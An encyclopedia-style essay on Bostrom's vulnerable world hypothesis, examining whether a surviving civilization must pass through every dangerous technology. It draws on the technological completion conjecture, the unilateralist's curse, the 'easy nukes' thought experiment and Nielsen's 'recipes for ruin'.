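# Technological maturity and existential risk: must a surviving civilization pass through every dangerous technology?

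## The vulnerable world and the claim that every danger must be survived

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance change radically first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It belongs to the study of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

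The vulnerable world hypothesis does not imply that a civilization can last only by inventing and surviving every technology able to destroy it. Bostrom does not assert this stronger claim, though it is easy to confuse with the hypothesis. This report calls it the filter claim, because under it dangerous technologies act as a series of filters that any lasting civilization must pass through.

### The urn and the hypothesis

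Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or bring mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than any particular care or wisdom. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

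"Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a weapon. It does have to destroy its own inventors. The European inventions that made ocean crossings and conquest possible were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom finds no case of a civilization destroyed by its own inventions, though he allows that a few local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have contributed to their own collapse by cutting down their forests.

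Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is a conditional: if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
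- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The "semi" matters because anarchy comes in degrees and exists at the bottom of society as well as at the top. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. That failure rate is tolerable while a murderer can kill only a few people. Bostrom describes several ways a new technology could make it intolerable, some involving small groups and others involving the incentives of great powers or whole populations.

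Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below extinction, at any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. A halving of world GDP would exceed any fall on record; the drop in the Great Depression was an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom chose this level because he mainly wants to know whether the danger could justify drastic remedies, and a person who hates surveillance might still accept a good deal of it to prevent the loss of whole regions. He also mentions a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, in which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe.

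The two versions differ greatly. If an engineered plague killed a fifth of the world's people and civilization rebuilt within a century, that would confirm the ordinary hypothesis, but we would learn very little about whether civilizations can last. Only the stricter version addresses the kind of danger in the filter claim.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is because the hypothesis asserts that at least one such technology exists among inventions that nobody has yet made, and a confident denial would have to cover all of them. But the filter claim is about *every* dangerous technology, so one that a lasting civilization could safely leave alone is enough to refute it.

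The hypothesis does not mean that civilization is doomed either, because its "unless" clause allows for survival. Bostrom calls the world stabilized against a vulnerability when changes in policing, governance or motives keep that vulnerability from leading to catastrophe.

### Maturity, catastrophe and two kinds of risk

Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted such outcomes by their relation to technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might go extinct before maturity, survive but never reach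 it ("permanent stagnation"), reach it in a badly and permanently flawed way, or reach it well but be ruined afterwards.

Under these definitions, a mature civilization need not have built everything it could build, which matters for the filter claim. Bostrom explains in a note that the technologies only have to be available, meaning that the civilization could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. So a civilization might reach maturity without ever assembling a doomsday weapon. Leaving the weapon unbuilt may provide real safety if only a few governments could build it, but if anyone could make it in a kitchen, most of the danger comes from the ability itself.

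Because permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, a civilization that stops for good below technological maturity has suffered one by definition. Bostrom concluded from this in 2002 that without technology, humanity's chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil. That is a judgment about lost potential. A society that stopped advancing and lived contentedly for a million years would have suffered an existential catastrophe in this sense, even though it survived. The argument that humanity must press on because stopping is an existential catastrophe therefore does not establish whether humanity could survive stopping.

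Dangers also differ in how they build up over time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a particular state, and a step or transition risk as one that arises from moving to a new state. Living on a flood plain is a state risk, because each further year there adds another chance of a flood. Surgery is a step risk, because the danger lies in the operation. Delay may help if surgeons improve or hurt if the patient weakens, but the danger does not simply accumulate with each month of waiting. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though the EA Forum also lists a 2013 text by Nick Beckstead as an earlier mention.

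Small state risks grow large if they last. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1 per cent a year, which comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. At that rate, the probability exceeds 60 per cent over a thousand years. For a transition risk, the main question is how well prepared the civilization is when it makes the transition. One technology can carry both kinds of risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been a transition risk. The nuclear arsenals built afterwards have posed a state risk every year since.

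The filter metaphor fits transition risks much better than state risks. A patient can get through an operation, but a city on a flood plain remains exposed to floods however many it survives. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability appears, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or when technological regress removes the capability. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable and has to keep surviving the technology.

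Bostrom allows that the world could still be vulnerable at technological maturity, if destruction keeps its advantage over defence. His 2013 paper was more hopeful, suggesting that the risk of ruin might be low for a civilization that reached maturity in good condition, since it could have many self-sustaining space colonies, better foresight, and fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. The two passages are compatible, because ruin can be improbable and still possible, but together they mean that maturity does not guarantee safety.

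The right pace of development also depends on how the two kinds of risk compare. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, reports that Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk of introducing it, which is a reason to take time. The guide also reports that Kenzi Amodei thought the absence of visible alien civilizations was a reason to question that judgment.

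### From Sagan to the urn

The idea of a dangerous passage is older than the urn metaphor. In *Pale blue dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined many planets where a species discovers science and, "in a flash", creates devices that can alter its world. Some civilizations survive this "time of perils" and others perish. Sagan thought that humanity had just entered its own, because for the first time a species on Earth had become able to wipe itself out. The same technology had also let it travel to other worlds. Sagan wrote that a species that kept accumulating power without wisdom would surely destroy itself.

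This looks like an early form of the filter claim, but in one respect it is the opposite. Sagan's survivors "place limits on what may and what must not be done", so they get through a dangerous *period* partly by choosing not to do some of the things they could.

Bostrom was less confident about limits in a 2002 paper. He wrote that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, and that a single breach would completely defeat a ban on something like a self-replicating nanorobot. He also made the statement closest to the filter claim in these writings, that superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, has dangers that "we will have to face at some point no matter what". However, that statement is about only one technology and comes in a passage on the order in which technologies should arrive.

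Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions the urn briefly and defines the black ball more narrowly than he later did: an intervention that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and admits no effective defence. The paper warns, conditionally, that humanity risks drawing such a ball if it keeps sampling before it has effective means of coordination, surveillance or control over hazardous information. The 2019 paper widened the definition, stated the hypothesis exactly and worked out the kinds of vulnerability. None of the three papers says that every black ball must be drawn.

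### Four premises

The hypothesis and the filter claim can come apart in either direction. Suppose the urn holds exactly one black ball, and a civilization that sees it coming bans the research and enforces the ban for good. The hypothesis is true of that world and the filter claim is false. Now suppose there are twenty unavoidable technologies, each with a one-in-twenty chance of causing extinction when it first appears. None of them makes devastation "extremely likely", so the hypothesis may well be false there, and yet anyone who lasts must have survived all twenty. (A ball that *invariably* destroys its inventor is a special case. Nobody survives it, so if such a ball were also unavoidable there would be no lasting civilizations at all.)

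To get to the filter claim one needs four premises:

1. Some possible technologies could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Continued research eventually reaches all of them.
3. There is no acceptable stopping place before technological maturity.
4. A civilization can neither skip any of these technologies nor make it harmless in advance.

The conclusion that a surviving civilization must pass through every dangerous technology does not follow if there are no such dangers to survive, if some can never be reached, or if a society can stop developing before it reaches them or find a way around them.

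The claim that dangerous technologies exist is the easiest of the four to believe. We can assess it partly through thought experiments about how things would have gone if the physical facts had been slightly less favorable, for instance if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The nuclear record is also relevant, because it is humanity's one long experience of living with a technology that might be able to end civilization. Neither shows how many such technologies remain.

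Whether research will eventually reach every dangerous technology is mostly a conceptual question. The usual argument that it will is based on the technological completion conjecture, which is that if scientific and technological effort does not cease, people will eventually obtain all important capabilities that are physically possible. The urn metaphor includes a similar assumption. Bostrom writes that if research continues and there is a black ball, "we will eventually reach it". This is natural for someone emptying an urn at random, but less obvious for laboratories that choose what to work on. Historical cases of technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt count against the premise, although a few decades of restraint are weak evidence about what will eventually be built.

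The premise about stopping places combines a question of fact with a question of value. On the question of fact, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could remain on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but in between it is burning fuel, and if it merely hovers it will crash when the fuel runs out. He also argues that the longer the time horizon, the less likely a civilization is to stay on a plateau without either rising to maturity or collapsing, and that Earth itself may become uninhabitable in around a billion years as the sun brightens. But the rocket analogy assumes that a society at a middling level of technology is running out of something, which is the point in dispute, and a limit of a billion years would still allow a very long stop. On the question of value, Bostrom holds that a general halt would require inventive activity to nearly cease everywhere,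 and would sacrifice so much that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Economic models of growth and risk help here by making explicit what a society gives up by slowing down and what it gains in safety.

The plain urn is least helpful for thinking about skipping or disarming a technology, since the color of each ball comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom acknowledges this and modifies the metaphor. He gives the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so that a hand can feel something of what it is about to draw, and joins some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. The textures make it possible to avoid a dangerous technology, but the bands make this hard because a useful line of research may bring a dangerous one with it. He also points out that even if every possible technology were bound to arrive, the order would still matter,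 since a defence that comes first can make a later weapon less dangerous. This point is enough to put the fourth premise in doubt without disputing the second. The evidence on the fourth premise comes from historical cases of restraint and from how well present attempts to prevent particular technologies are going.

Probability models assume a series of unavoidable dangers and calculate the chance of surviving them all, so they can show what the premises would imply but not whether the premises are true. Astronomers have so far found no signs of other civilizations. We would expect this if technological civilizations were common and nearly all of them perished at some filter, but also if life hardly ever began.

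## Arguments that continued research reaches every possible technology

Bostrom (2009) stated the technological completion conjecture precisely in *The Future of Humanity*: if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom repeated the idea in 2014, in *Superintelligence* and in a talk.

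The entry's own summary omits the words "important" and "basic" and covers all technological capabilities that physics allows, which makes the conjecture much bolder. A basic capability is something people can do, such as destroying a city or reading a genome, and several different technologies may provide it. People could therefore obtain every important capability and still leave many particular devices uninvented. So the conjecture, even if true, does not imply that a civilization must invent every weapon it could.

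### Why neglected discoveries might arrive anyway

Bostrom compares the space of capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring. On this view, funding decisions affect the order and timing of discoveries, but not which discoveries are eventually made.

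Bostrom gives two reasons why continued research should reach even neglected technologies. Researchers may arrive at a capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Laser enrichment of uranium is one example. Bostrom thinks it sensible to discourage this research, since a way of making weapons-grade material that needed less space or energy would weaken an important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. But even if nobody funded it for fifty years, engineers would go on improving lasers for surgery and manufacturing, which would probably reduce the work left to do.

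The conjecture allows for chance, and Bostrom accepts that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a different time and place, or not at all. The conjecture could also be false. Some capability might be too difficult to achieve however long people try, or people might never develop something they could have, even while research in general continues.

He argues that a long series of hard steps only means a long wait, provided that each step is feasible. A permanent barrier would require something worse, such as a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or assemble it from separately tested parts. He thinks such barriers are unlikely to block all the paths to a radically more advanced condition, which include biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This is a good reply to the view that technology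 as a whole will stall. It is weaker support for the filter claim, which covers every dangerous technology, because a permanent barrier to just one of them would be an exception.

### Competition

The conjecture needs a force that does for research what gravity does when it levels sand, and competition is one candidate. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, a family of views that technology follows its own logic and largely shapes society. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he cites an old saying against determinism, that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, and replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

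When a new technology appears, most groups may be free to ignore it. But if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to those who have. A technology can spread this way even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe's example is the agricultural revolution, which probably made the median person less healthy and worse off for a long time, and which gave rise to inequality and warfare. The spread of farming is much easier to explain if farming societies could outgrow and outfight their neighbors than if history were only the sum of what people tried to achieve.

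Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this way of thinking. Social constructivists study in detail how particular inventions developed. They find competing visions and many dead ends, and conclude that an invention such as the bicycle was not guaranteed to take the form it did. Some critics add that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining alternatives, and they now make the same complaint about predictions of advanced AI. Dafoe grants that the detailed studies answer the constructivists' own questions, but thinks their methods are badly suited to explaining long trends, such as faster transport or civilizations' growing use of energy. He also thinks that people trying to change history should know where they will meet resistance from the system, so that they can work where their efforts will last.

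Both sides may be right at different scales, which complicates the filter claim. Destructive power in general seems to grow over the long run, but whether anyone ever devises a particular pathogen may be much more contingent, like the shape of the bicycle.

Competition also spreads only technologies that give their users an advantage. A device that kills its owner along with everyone else gives none, so the pressure Dafoe describes would not spread it. The pressure does apply to technologies that are useful now but dangerous later, to those that are useful to each adopter but ruinous once everyone has adopted them, and to research that has both a profitable use and a catastrophic one. These are probably the cases to worry about, but other black balls could exist.

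### Many independent actors

A technology that offers no advantage can also be developed if many parties are able to develop it, because only one of them has to go ahead. Suppose that each of n parties independently has a probability p of doing so. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is a little under 10 per cent with 10 parties, about 63 per cent with 100, and more than 99 per cent with 500.

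Bostrom describes how this might happen to a scientific secret. In his story, a government bans nuclear physics because it has learned of an easy way to make a bomb, but it cannot reveal the reason. Physicists who can no longer do their work try to guess it. Some succeed, and a few of those tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret to prove that the ban is useless, or because they believe openness does more good than harm. Even if nothing leaks, scientists abroad will discover the same thing independently.

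The person who publishes for good reasons illustrates what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people must each decide whether to do something that affects everyone, and each separately estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If any one of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average, so the group acts too often. Suppose that publishing a result would be harmful, and that each scientist who knows of it is well-meaning and reasonably careful but has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. With five such scientists, the chance that somebody publishes is about 58 per cent, and with ten it is about 83 per cent.

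A scientist who understands the unilateralist's curse can counter it by deferring to colleagues. If nine of them have had the same result for a year and kept quiet, their silence is evidence that publishing is a mistake.

These figures all assume that the parties decide independently. If 100 laboratories look at the same evidence and follow the same rule, they may act or refrain together, and the chance that anyone acts could stay close to 1 per cent. Higher costs also reduce the number of parties able to act. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, a sum that very few organizations could spend, especially in secret. The argument is strongest for things that one person can do cheaply, such as releasing information.

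A similar calculation applies to bans over time. If the chance of a breach is 10 per cent in every century, a ban has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about half a per cent chance of lasting five thousand. Bostrom notes, in discussing civilizations that repeatedly collapse and recover, that a pattern with some chance of ending in each period is certain to end eventually unless that chance falls toward zero fast enough. The same is true of bans. If the chance of a breach starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the ban has about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. Whether restraint can last therefore depends on whether it becomes easier or harder to maintain over time.

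### A space too large to search

Nielsen writes in a footnote that most technologies will never be discovered, because the number of possible arrangements of matter and information is exponentially large. For example, a small protein made of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each place, has about 10^130 possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Faster computers cannot be relied on to find the useful arrangements, because many search problems are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them and probably none exists. Nielsen concludes that there are likely many powerful technologies that no amount of intelligence or computing power will ever uncover.

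He calls this "almost obviously true" in passing, without arguing for it in detail. The claim is probably right about individual designs, but Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities.

A vast number of proteins might do the same job, and people need to find only one of them. The size of the space is a problem for the conjecture only where an important capability depends on a few rare designs that no theory helps people find.

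Nielsen himself argues that large numbers offer little comfort, because dangerous weapons usually come from a search guided by improved understanding. Some people argue that ice-nine, the fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, must be impossible, because otherwise it would have formed by chance at some point in Earth's history. He replies that chance has tried only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while an adversary who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising ones. Undiscoverable weapons are exceptions to the filter claim as originally worded, but a defender can restate it to cover only the dangerous technologies that people are able to find, and the exceptions don't make those any easier to avoid.

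### Capabilities that nobody uses

Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Knowing how to build something can also be far from having it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read Taylor's remarks and then worked out a design, so Taylor's silence did not protect the idea for long. But building the bomb still required plutonium, which nobody knows an easy way to produce and which governments control under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

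The danger of an invention also depends on what already exists around it. Fire is much less threatening in a city with fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building rules, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. Nielsen therefore thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is really about collections of technologies and the institutions that go with them. The same invention could endanger one civilization but not another.

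Civilization might learn to coordinate before it invents the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom describes a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and multinational organizations, and says that extrapolating it might suggest an eventual "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Such a world would have little of the competition that Dafoe describes and far fewer parties able to act alone. The singleton could refrain from building a weapon it knew how to build for as long as it lasted. However, Bostrom warns that a government strong enough to monitor everyone could become a permanent tyranny. Coordination also might not arrive before the worst inventions, but the completion conjecture gives no reason to think that it must arrive too late.

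### Whether a civilization could stop

The conjecture applies only while research continues, so a civilization might avoid some technologies by stopping research. Bostrom sets out four difficulties with expecting this. Enough people would have to turn against a process of innovation that now looks almost unstoppable. The halt would have to cover every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Whatever caused it must not itself transform the human condition, as worldwide mind control or total surveillance might.

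These are serious obstacles to a universal and permanent halt, but they do not show that one is impossible. Bostrom describes how a plateau might last under a very stable political system that uses surveillance and control of the population to preserve the status quo, though this would be a grim way to stop. A civilization that only wanted to delay the most dangerous research until it was better prepared would not need so complete a halt.

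### Whether stopping would be a catastrophe

Bostrom classes permanent stagnation with extinction because he assumes, for simplicity, that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it does not depend on when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. If Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, there would be at least 10^16 future lives. If humanity's descendants spread through space and lived mostly as minds running on computers, his lower estimate is 10^52 lives. On those figures, a civilization that stayed on Earth would lose almost all the possible value, even if all its members lived well.

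Someone who denies that merely possible people have a claim to exist would say that a plateau wrongs none of the 10^52 people who would never live, though people alive during it might miss benefits such as cures and longer lives. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our duties to the future on loyalty to a shared human project of justice, knowledge and culture. Extinction would end that project, while a plateau would cut off some of it, notably the parts of science that need new instruments, but leave much of it intact.

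Bostrom writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might prevent a worse one. Someone who believed that further research would almost certainly cause extinction could therefore accept his definitions and still prefer to stop the research.

His assumptions are also a reason not to hurry. Because the future he envisions is so long, he describes even a delay of several million years as brief, provided that humanity eventually gets onto the right track. A pause has risks that build up for as long as it lasts, but the enormous numbers are a reason only against stopping forever.

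Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader challenge in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the dominant way of studying existential risk depends on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transcending human limits through technology, the aim of maximizing total well-being, and the view that the far future matters most. They pointed out that few people share all three. They wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and they wanted many more people to take part in decisions about risk.

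In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk, and that a majority of the world's people would plausibly favor it after reasonable deliberation. This is convincing for extinction, but it is much less clear that most people, after deliberating, would put a contented society with limited technology in the same category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore weakens the case that no stopping place is acceptable, but it does not show whether any stopping place would be safe.

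### Giving up one line of research

Most proposals for restraint are far more modest than a general halt. Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", but in the same passage he says that it can make sense to forgo particularly perilous directions. A general halt would forfeit every future medicine and require stopping everyone everywhere from inventing anything. These objections do not apply to a narrow ban, such as one on laser enrichment of uranium, which would forfeit at most slightly cheaper nuclear energy.

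Under a narrow ban, related research continues, so the forbidden step may get easier every decade and more people may become able to take it. A general halt would be much harder to begin, but it would keep each forbidden invention about as difficult as it was. A narrow ban can last only if monitoring and agreement improve faster than the forbidden work gets easier.

Which of these wins depends on how close a dangerous technology is to useful ones, how many parties could develop it, how visible their work would be, and whether the chance of a breach falls as a prohibition ages. These factors differ from one technology to another, so reasoning about urns and boxes cannot settle the question. A weapon that needs a rare material and a large factory is a far better candidate for permanent restraint than one that needs only a published recipe and ordinary laboratory equipment.

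## Thought experiments about technologies that are fatal by default

Nuclear weapons need a rare material and a large industrial effort, which has helped governments keep them away from individuals and small groups. Nobody chose this fact about physics or could have known it before the 1930s. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. This alternative history, which he calls "easy nukes", is his main illustration of how a black ball might work.

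### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom keeps this history but supposes that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

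Szilard sees that he must keep this secret, but he has no good way to do it. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing but doesn't tell them why, few will listen. If he does tell them, more people will know the secret. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could work it out. Suppose Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt, as they did in reality, but the government bans nuclear physics instead of building a bomb. The ban fails because people leak the secret and scientists abroad rediscover it.

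The government can then try to control the materials. It cannot abolish metal, but it could stop glass production and confiscate windowpanes and batteries. Even so, broken glass would lie around for years, and some people would hide their batteries. The public would probably accept such measures only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. Bostrom expects the bombers to include nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what would happen.

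He gives the story two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors would pass the secret down, and if they forgot it, later physicists would find it again. The second ending might well be an existential catastrophe even if millions survived, since any society that recovered glass and electricity would be in the same danger again.

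A nuclear explosion releases a lot of energy, but the energy is cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, and that one large American warhead cost about $8,000 per kiloton, including its development. The amount of energy released therefore does not explain why the bomb was so hard to build.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

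Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to devastate civilization. Very few people would want to do this, but so many would have the means that some would do it.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were more fragile, and missile launches were very hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed. In a crisis, even leaders who wanted peace might have attacked for fear that the other side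 was about to.

A Type 2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Changing people's values would help only a little. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people's values changed so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, that would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

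Finally, a Type 0 vulnerability is a hidden risk of accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type 0 only if it results from bad luck rather than rivalry, so that even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. If the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany, that would have been Type 2a.

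Bostrom considers the strangelet disaster extremely improbable, and adds that if it did happen, a mistake in the safety analysis would be the more likely explanation. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) recalls pointing out major flaws in the risk assessments for particle colliders in 2000, and meeting resistance even to the idea that a risk should be weighed by its impact as well as its probability. If we know only that the chance of destroying the Earth is at most 2 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths could be as high as about 100,000. The true chance may be far smaller, but a bound that high does not show that the experiment is acceptable.

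Only the hidden accident closely resembles a filter, because the danger lies in the first use and a civilization that survives it is safe from that accident. Easy nukes would remain a danger as long as people knew how to make them and had no defence. The danger of a safe first strike would last until the rivals disarmed, made peace or found a way to protect their weapons.

### Ease of use and damage per use

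A technology can be a Type 1 vulnerability without letting one person end civilization. The more damage each use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still count. Bostrom shows this with three variations:

- In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Civilization would clearly be vulnerable.
- In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive.
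- In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The two moderately easy cases take the same effort and differ only in whether the damage spreads. A weapon that spreads by itself has to succeed only once, while bombs that each destroy one city would have to go off hundreds of times. The bombers would not need to cooperate or even know of each other.

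### How many people it would take

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people whom no punishment would deter from mass destruction. One in a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people is about 8,000. If 5 per cent of those 8,000 each destroyed a different city, the world would lose 400 cities.

The outcome depends just as much on how many of the 8,000 could get hold of the technology. Suppose using it takes a skill that one person in a thousand has, and the skill is equally common among the 8,000. Then eight people have both the motive and the ability. If each could destroy one city, the result would be terrible but probably not the end of civilization. Eight people would be far more than enough to end it if each could start a plague that killed billions.

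The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this reasoning into a formula. If E people can end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so each year, the median time until somebody does is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he uses the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. The median would be about 39 years if each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization, and about 3,900 years if the chance were 1 in a billion.

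Nobody knows which value of P is more accurate, and E is just as hypothetical. The 180,000 scientists represent the people who could exploit a civilization-ending technique that nobody has yet described, so the calculation assumes that such a technique exists. Sotos also grants that any civilization can abandon any technology, but he expects biotechnology to be hard to give up because any species that evolved would want to cure its own genetic diseases.

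One objection is that hardly anyone wants mass death. Most terrorists want things they could not enjoy in a ruined world, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want to kill everyone for its own sake are much rarer. Whatever drives them may also make them bad at laboratory work or at holding a team together. If so, even the figure of eight is too high.

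Bostrom replies that a person need not want the end of the world to destroy a city. Hatred, extortion, revenge or delusion might be enough, and after the first attack everyone would know of the idea. He also points out that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The point about incompetence is a good one for difficult technologies, but it is much weaker for easy ones, which incompetent people could use too. The objection about motives still has some force for a weapon that can kill billions in one use, because Bostrom's guess of one in a million is for people willing to destroy a city, and the proportion willing to kill everyone could be far lower.

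Society might instead try to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks halving it might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, ten or several thousand. He suggests treating each tenfold range as about equally likely (a uniform prior over orders of magnitude). If the residual falls from 8,000 people to 4,000, this prevents a disaster only when the number required lies between those two figures. That range covers about 0.3 of the 3.9 tenfold steps from 1 to 8,000, so halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk.

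The result depends on our not knowing how many attackers a weapon would take. If we knew that it would take about 5,000, halving the residual would be decisive. Vetting can also do much more while only a few people are able to use a technology. If the technology worked at first only in one kind of specialist laboratory, stricter vetting of the staff might gain several years to prepare other protection.

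### Recipes for ruin

A world with easy nukes would need different physics from ours, and it might not contain glass, metal or people. Bostrom notices a similar problem with his climate example. Carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the distant past, so if the climate had been as sensitive as he imagines, complex life would probably never have evolved. As a less drastic change, he suggests imagining that industry had found far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases and also damage the ozone layer.

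Nielsen looked for an example that would need no change in the laws of nature. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean easily followed instructions that could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic damage, and that are almost impossible to govern. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet.

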